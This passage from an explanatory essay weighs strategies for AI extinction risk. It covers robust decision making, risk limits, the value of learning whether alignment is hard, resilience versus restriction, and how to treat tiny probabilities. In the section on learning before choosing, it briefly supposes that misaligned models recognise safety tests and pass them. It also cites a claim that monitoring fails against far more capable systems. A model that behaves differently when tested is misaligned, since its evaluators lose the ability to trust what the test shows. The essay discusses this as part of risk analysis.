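Mogensen and Thorstad explain the steps with a climate study from 2000, in which Lempert and another researcher compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They built a model of an economy, worked out plausible ranges for the unknown quantities, and selected 1,611 possible futures from those ranges. They then measured each policy's regret under different conditions. The combination could do better than the tax alone if buyers' preferences differed and either the technology became cheaper at scale or buyers could learn about it by using it. The last step is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails and use them to design a better one.

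A similar study of AI strategies would be useful mainly for that last step. It might show, for example, that a national lead does badly only if alignment is hard and nobody notices in time. Planners could then look for a version of the strategy that makes people more likely to notice in time.

Lempert and his colleagues usually recommend a strategy that does well enough in as many futures as possible, even if it is rarely the best. Somebody has to decide what counts as well enough. For *p* between 20% and 60%, the slowdown keeps the expected loss below 30 over more of the range than the national lead does. If the limit is 25 instead, the national lead meets it over more of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on where to set such a limit. They also suspect that aiming for "as many futures as possible" implicitly uses probabilities, since counting futures means giving each of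 them some weight. The method is too new for its record to establish whether it leads to better long-term decisions.

### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a maximum acceptable risk. Globaia's *How It Could Go* compares such limits with forecasts about AI. For a single existing dam, the tolerated risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. To compare this with a forecast for 2100, Globaia assumes a constant yearly risk *r* over 75 years:

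1 − (chance of extinction by 2100) = (1 − *r*)⁷⁵

The superforecasters' 0.38% then becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit for the dam. The AI experts in the same tournament gave 3%, which is about 1 in 2,500 a year, or four times the limit. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is over 1% a year, at least a hundred times the limit. A dam failure is a local disaster, so the limit for something that could kill everyone should presumably be much lower.

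A fixed limit has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody may launch a system unless it can be shown to meet the limit, so ignorance is a reason for caution.

The main objection is that a limit can't rank strategies that all exceed it. Lifland puts the takeover risk at 28% even under a verified slowdown, so no plan in his list comes close to meeting the standard for a dam. A shutdown might meet that standard while it lasted, but the race that followed its collapse would not. A limit on the risk from AI also doesn't count the deaths and disasters that a safe AI could prevent. Whether AI meets the limit still depends on disputed probabilities, because it would meet the standard for a dam on the superforecasters' figure.

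### Learning before choosing

Governments could also try to find out how hard alignment is before committing to a strategy. At *p* = 50%, the best available strategies in the invented table lose 29 points. A government that learned the answer first would race if alignment were easy, losing 5, and slow down if it were hard, losing 38. The average loss is 21.5, so learning the answer first is worth 7.5 points. It is worth less to a government that is already fairly sure. At *p* = 10%, it is worth 3.9.

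Real research gives less reliable answers. Suppose a research programme would produce a reassuring result 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. At *p* = 50%, the programme is worth 5.1 points. If it would produce a reassuring result 60% of the time instead of 10% when alignment is hard, perhaps because misaligned models recognise the tests, it is worth only 2.1 points. Better tests can therefore be worth a lot even if they don't make any AI system safer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* similarly calls a better understanding of the risk a regulatory safeguard in itself.

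The information is useful only if people can still change course. According to the difficulty-based ranking, cooperative development is the easiest strategy to leave. A national lead is much harder to give up, because it starts an arms race and destroys the trust a treaty needs. A moratorium can give way to cooperative development, though AI may then advance dangerously fast.

The best strategy to begin with can depend on whether people can switch later. At *p* = 20%, committing permanently to the slowdown has an expected loss of 23.6, compared with 16.4 for the national lead. But if a short slowdown revealed how hard alignment is and people could then switch freely, the expected loss would be 11.6 plus any loss from starting slowly. That is better than the national lead as long as the slow start adds less than 4.8 points. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can therefore reject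 a long slowdown and still support a short one.

Governments can also prepare to switch in the other direction. Suppose a country pursues a national lead but spends 2 points on inspection technology and negotiations for a later slowdown. If alignment is hard, the country has a 50% chance of noticing early enough to get the full benefit of slowing down. The loss is 10 if alignment is easy and 46 if it is hard, which makes this mixed strategy the best of the four when *p* is between 33% and 56%. If the chance of noticing in time is 80%, that range widens to between 21% and 69%.

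Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar policy for the United States. The government would focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keeping as many long-term options as possible, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of AI. *Radical Optionality* likewise treats AI governance as decision making under extreme uncertainty, in which even developers may not know what their systems can do.

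Keeping options open is difficult because some of them, such as a verified slowdown, may expire before it is clear how hard alignment is. A government that waits for better evidence without preparing anything will still be racing when it gets that evidence, and may no longer be able to slow down.

### Plans with more than one way to succeed

Uncertainty also affects how people should build a plan. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans that work only if every one of their assumptions is true. Its example is Google's April 2025 safety plan, the paper by Shah and colleagues. The essay lists eight of the conditions that plan depends on, including that AI improves without sudden jumps, that evaluators can detect dangerous abilities, and that AI useful enough to help solve alignment is not itself an existential threat. If eight independent conditions each had a 90% chance of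 being true, the plan would have a 43% chance of working.

A broader plan contains several measures that depend on different conditions, so it succeeds if any one of them works. If three independent measures each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Google's plan has some of this breadth, since the company would try both to give its models the right goals and to contain models that turn out to have the wrong ones.

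AI safety measures are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions are favourable, and each of three measures works 80% of the time if they are and 20% of the time if they are not. Each measure has a 50% chance of working overall, but the chance that at least one works is 74%, compared with about 88% if they were independent. Adding more measures of the same kind helps less than adding one that would work even if alignment is very hard. The essay considers Barnett and Scher's report the broadest plan so far, and their preferred strategy, an off switch and halt, appears to depend on the fewest conditions.

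A commenter on the essay suggests that breadth might not help at all if a model became vastly superhuman during a single 16-hour training run, without earlier warning, because every layer of the plan could fail at once. The commenter thinks such a jump is unlikely, because AI abilities have so far grown fairly predictably with the resources that go into training.

Measures can also work against each other. For example, restricting access to powerful models conflicts with spreading it, and the debate about resilience centres on this conflict.

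### Resilience as a policy for people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor, the academics who reject p(doom) as a basis for policy, propose an alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

- People who fear superintelligence and people who expect AI to be a normal technology will probably never agree, and evidence is unlikely to settle the matter soon.
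- Compromise often won't work. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might help contain a superintelligence but would leave society dependent on those companies.
- Governments should therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They should also avoid limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
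- Resilience meets this standard better than restrictions do.

They call many of their proposals "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of AI incidents, more technical expertise in government and better defences against known dangers. These policies would do well under the regret rule above because they are useful whether alignment is easy or hard.

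*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the same two writers published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restricting access to AI depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading models within months. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared. Resilience puts defences in many places. Against an engineered pandemic, for example, companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

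They admit that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a serious practical weakness, because a strategy that needs competent work from hundreds of organisations may be less feasible than it looks, even if nobody objects to it.

The strongest reply is that resilience fails if a takeover comes suddenly, because people can only recover from a disaster if they are still in charge afterwards. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors agree that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time. But they expect these defences to fail against much more capable systems. They compare the problem to espionage, where an organisation with good computer security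 still needs to know whether its employees are working for the enemy.

They also quote Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that they see no need to plan further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios. Resilience as a complete strategy therefore depends on a disputed assumption about speed, just as racing depends on one about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hold that a policy should at least do no harm if its assumptions turn out to be false, but some of their proposals may not meet that standard. They accept that releasing models openly and promoting competition could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while staying ready to change course. Changing course may be too late if the models are already public, because nobody can take them back.

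Their position has since moved somewhat closer to their critics'. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and want early warning of AI that automates AI research. They support a broad range of defences, including alignment, but consider resilience the most neglected and want it to become central. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

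The "no regret" measures deserve support from both camps, but they don't determine which strategy to choose. If better defences reduced the loss from hard alignment by 5 points under every strategy in the invented table, the break-even points would stay at 9% and 50%. Better defences would change the choice only if they helped some strategies more than others. They might help racing most if the typical failure is a series of disasters that people survive, but barely help it if the typical failure is a sudden takeover.

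## Small probabilities of very large losses

Even a very small probability can add a lot to expected loss if the possible loss is large enough. Some critics think AI risk looks important only for this reason. They may mean that an AI catastrophe is very improbable, which is inconsistent with many of the estimates above. Or they may mean that one person or programme can change the probability only very slightly, which is usually true even if the catastrophe is likely.

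A small reduction in the risk of extinction can still matter a great deal. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) discusses a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of extinction scenarios described earlier. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians reduced the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This is right only if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size would save only about 800,000 lives.

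The figure of eight million lives includes only people alive today, and would be the same if the risk fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. But it is correct only if the work lowers the risk. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by speeding up AI research. It would then save only 1.6 million lives in expectation. Gowers joined the institute's advisory panel because he doesn't know how worried he should be.

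### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate of a risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here *X* is the catastrophe, and *A* means that the argument is sound. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has estimated only P(*X* given *A*).

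In an invented case, an argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. It has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. That is 500 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

An estimate of 1% for the chance that an argument is flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. An argument can also fail because its theory or model is inadequate, even if the calculations are correct. Arguments about AI contain little calculation, so a more likely flaw is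 that they leave out a route to catastrophe.

Physicists have faced the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. But if the safety argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total risk would be about 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times the physicist's figure.

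One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any other value is higher than one in a billion. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of catastrophe, but their argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 50%. The chance of survival rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. Moderate estimates hardly change. With the earlier invented figures, an argument for a 10% risk would give 9.95%.

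A second, independent argument can restore some confidence. If it also gives a risk of one in a million and has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments are flawed is only one in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about one in 170,000. But two arguments that both assume slow AI progress could easily be flawed together.

The formula doesn't show that the risk is high, because nobody can calculate P(*X* given not *A*). If that probability were one in 10,000 instead of 5%, the total risk in the first example would be only about two in a million. People who quote extremely low risks therefore have to explain why their argument is so reliable, or why the risk would be low even if it failed.

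### Pascal's mugging

Nobody can rule out far-fetched claims with complete certainty, and this allows a kind of extortion. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun, so he asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to return with more money the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly refuses, because he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than a promise of 100.

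The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep a promise of any size at one in 10 quadrillion. He values his 10 livres at one happy day. When the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, minus the one day his money is worth. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

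EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* distinguishes the problem from Pascal's wager because the mugger offers a finite reward rather than an infinite one. Pascal could have refused if the mugger's promises became less credible in proportion to their size, as they did when the mugger offered money. But the probability that the mugger will keep a promise isn't guaranteed to always fall fast enough.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the story to a pub. A stranger warns that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. The brewery that makes the stranger's favourite ale is also developing vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint might save humanity. Even without the stranger, everyday acts have some tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival. Someone who strictly maximised expected value would therefore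 have to worry constantly about which act was least likely to cause extinction.

### A paradox for every theory

It seems obvious that Pascal should refuse, but it is hard to find a general rule that implies he should. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with another story. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This looks like a good trade, so the person accepts. Each further trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

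| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, the person is practically certain to die that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the result looks terrible. Any theory has to accept at least one of three conclusions:

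- **Recklessness:** The last ticket really is better than the first. More generally, it is worth giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently large.
- **Timidity:** At some point the person should refuse a trade, because no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

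Someone with intransitive preferences might pay a little to trade one ticket for another several times, then pay to get the first ticket back and start again.

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Suppose ten billion happy years is close to the limit, and a coin toss will give someone that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They are then offered 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads instead, in return for one more second of misery on tails. Someone who accepts the limit could refuse, which seems absurdly cautious. The limit could also make the value of helping people on Earth depend on how many happy lives distant galaxies contain, since those lives might already bring the universe close to it.

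A limit on losses is even harder to defend. It would mean that, beyond some point, extra years of suffering hardly made things worse.

Recklessness has its own strange results. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a half chance of winning 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. This makes the gamble better than any prize the player can win, so a winner should always be willing to exchange the prize for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories have a version of this problem, unless they give up an even more basic principle. Reckless theories also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

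The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a simpler response in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He regards decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge, and says people can put it aside when it leads to paradox. This is probably what sensible people do. But he doesn't say how large a value has to be before the tool breaks, which somebody applying it to extinction would want to know.

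### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to avoid recklessness is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting".

One of Monton's arguments starts from the usual reason for maximising expected value, which is that it works well in the long run. If people take the same gamble often enough, their average result comes close to its expected value. But people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to win a gamble with odds of one in a quadrillion by repeating it. People who care how their lives actually go therefore have good reason to refuse it.

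Wilkinson replies in *In defence of fanaticism* that this is less convincing for moral decisions, because countless people make them. If everyone maximises expected value, some of the long shots will succeed. This reply works best for separate gambles, such as many research projects on different diseases. It is weaker for human extinction from AI, because everyone's efforts affect the same event and humanity can't average its results over many tries.

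A discounter also has to choose a threshold. *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions two historical proposals. Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton lets individuals choose their own threshold, within reason.

A more serious difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how narrowly people describe it. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over 75 years is about 1 in 270,000 for each day, which is below both historical thresholds. Someone who considered each day separately could ignore the whole risk. Kosonen points out that discounters have no rule for deciding how narrowly to describe an outcome.

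Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called tail discounting, which ranks all the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores the extremes at either end, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, people would ignore the worst outcomes whose combined probability is below that. Treating extinction on each day as a separate outcome no longer causes it to be ignored, because these outcomes are next to each other in the ranking and their probabilities add up. Kosonen also thinks extinction is probably not at the extreme end, because a future full of suffering would be worse and is likely enough not to be ignored.

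But ignoring every probability below a sharp threshold produces odd choices near it. Saving one life with a probability just above the threshold would be better than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that people who ignore small risks don't care how small the risks are or how bad the outcomes would be. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either recommends the long shots it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences.

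### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would use it to prevent one death from malaria for certain. The other would use it for speculative physics research that has a minuscule chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better, however small the chance. Most philosophers treat this kind of conclusion as a reason to reject a theory that implies it.

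He gives little weight to the feeling that this is absurd, because people's feelings about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

His most unusual argument involves the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone prefers a safe, modest gain to a tiny chance of an enormous one. They want the world to contain as much value as possible, but they don't know how much happiness there was in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. Their choice can't change that amount, so they add the same uncertain quantity to the value of both options. If their uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the risky option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total and a better chance of reaching some, which makes it hard to deny that the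 risky option is better.

Yet the same person knows they would prefer the safe option again if archaeologists discovered the exact amount, whatever it turned out to be. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than accepting long shots. Since people can't reasonably avoid long shots, he sees no reason to reject expected value theory. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends a similar argument against later objections.

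These arguments show that refusing every long shot has drawbacks, but not that those drawbacks are worse than Pascal handing over his wallet. They also assume that value can grow without limit. Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today has at most about eight billion lives to consider, so they can multiply probabilities by lives without facing the mugger's offer. For them, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving everyone is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a life.

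### From 10% to one in a billion

How much this matters for AI depends on how large the risk is. Kosonen assumes that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove at least a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. She also estimates that $10,000 spent on malaria prevention saves 2.5 lives, so $1 billion would save 250,000 if the same rate held. The table compares the two uses of money, counting only people alive today.

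| Risk of extinction | Reduction from $1 billion | Lives saved in expectation | Compared with malaria prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 32 times as many |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | About a third as many |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | About a three-millionth as many |

The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to a 10% risk. Both the risk and the programme's effect on it are far above any threshold that people have proposed for ignoring small probabilities. The case for the spending doesn't depend on counting future generations or assuming enormous values. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise dismisses the objection because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

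At 0.1%, the risk is still above the historical thresholds, but the programme's effect on it falls between Condorcet's threshold and Buffon's higher one. Malaria prevention also saves more people alive today than the programme does. Counting future generations can reverse that comparison without astronomical assumptions. On Kosonen's figures, AI safety would be better if humanity lasted another 265 years. Not every precaution is worthwhile at 0.1%, however. The slowdown in an earlier example was worthwhile only at a risk above 2%, so its expected loss is enough to count against it here, without any rule for ignoring small probabilities.

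At a probability of one in a billion, the objections apply fully. AI safety would match malaria prevention only if about 25 quadrillion people could live in the future. Humanity would reach that number if it survived on Earth for a billion years, so the spending might still be justified under a reckless theory. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018), who later worked on Plan A, called it naive to insist that reducing extinction risk should come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion, because every view about tiny probabilities is controversial.

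But it would be very hard to justify an estimate of the risk as low as one in a billion. Even if the argument for that estimate had only a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk were only 0.1% if it was flawed, the total risk would be about one in 100,000.

### Acting alone and acting together

Even if the risk is 10%, one person's effect on it can be smaller than any of these thresholds. If 10,000 people contributed equally to a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, each would lower the risk by one in 10 million, which would still save about 800 lives in expectation. The EA Forum compares such work to voting, where one vote almost never changes the result. If a vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $10 billion to the country, the vote is worth $1,000. Kokotajlo similarly argues that it is hard to dismiss most work on the long-run future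 without also dismissing voting, seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors.

In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people can launch 100,000 defences against it. Each defence costs little and has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Launching them all gives a 99.3% chance of success. But if everyone in charge of a defence ignored probabilities below 1 in 10,000, nobody would launch anything. Kosonen concludes it is plausible that people should consider what the whole group can achieve.

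A commenter on *Summary* asks why anyone should care about the group's probability when they control only their own choice. The asteroid example doesn't require them to. The first defence saves 400,000 lives in expectation. If everyone else has already launched, the last one saves about 2,700, because the others will probably succeed without it. Each is worth launching if it costs little. Rounding a small effect down to zero is a mistake, and people can avoid it without taking credit for what everyone else does.

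A government can fund or cancel all the defences, so it should compare their total cost with the full 99.3%. A researcher choosing a career, or a donor adding to a large fund, should estimate the difference their own contribution makes. Their estimate may be very small, but it is unlike Pascal's if it comes from dividing a substantial effect among many people. If nobody has good evidence that the whole programme reduces the risk, the comparison with voting doesn't help, and the donor's estimate is closer to Pascal's.
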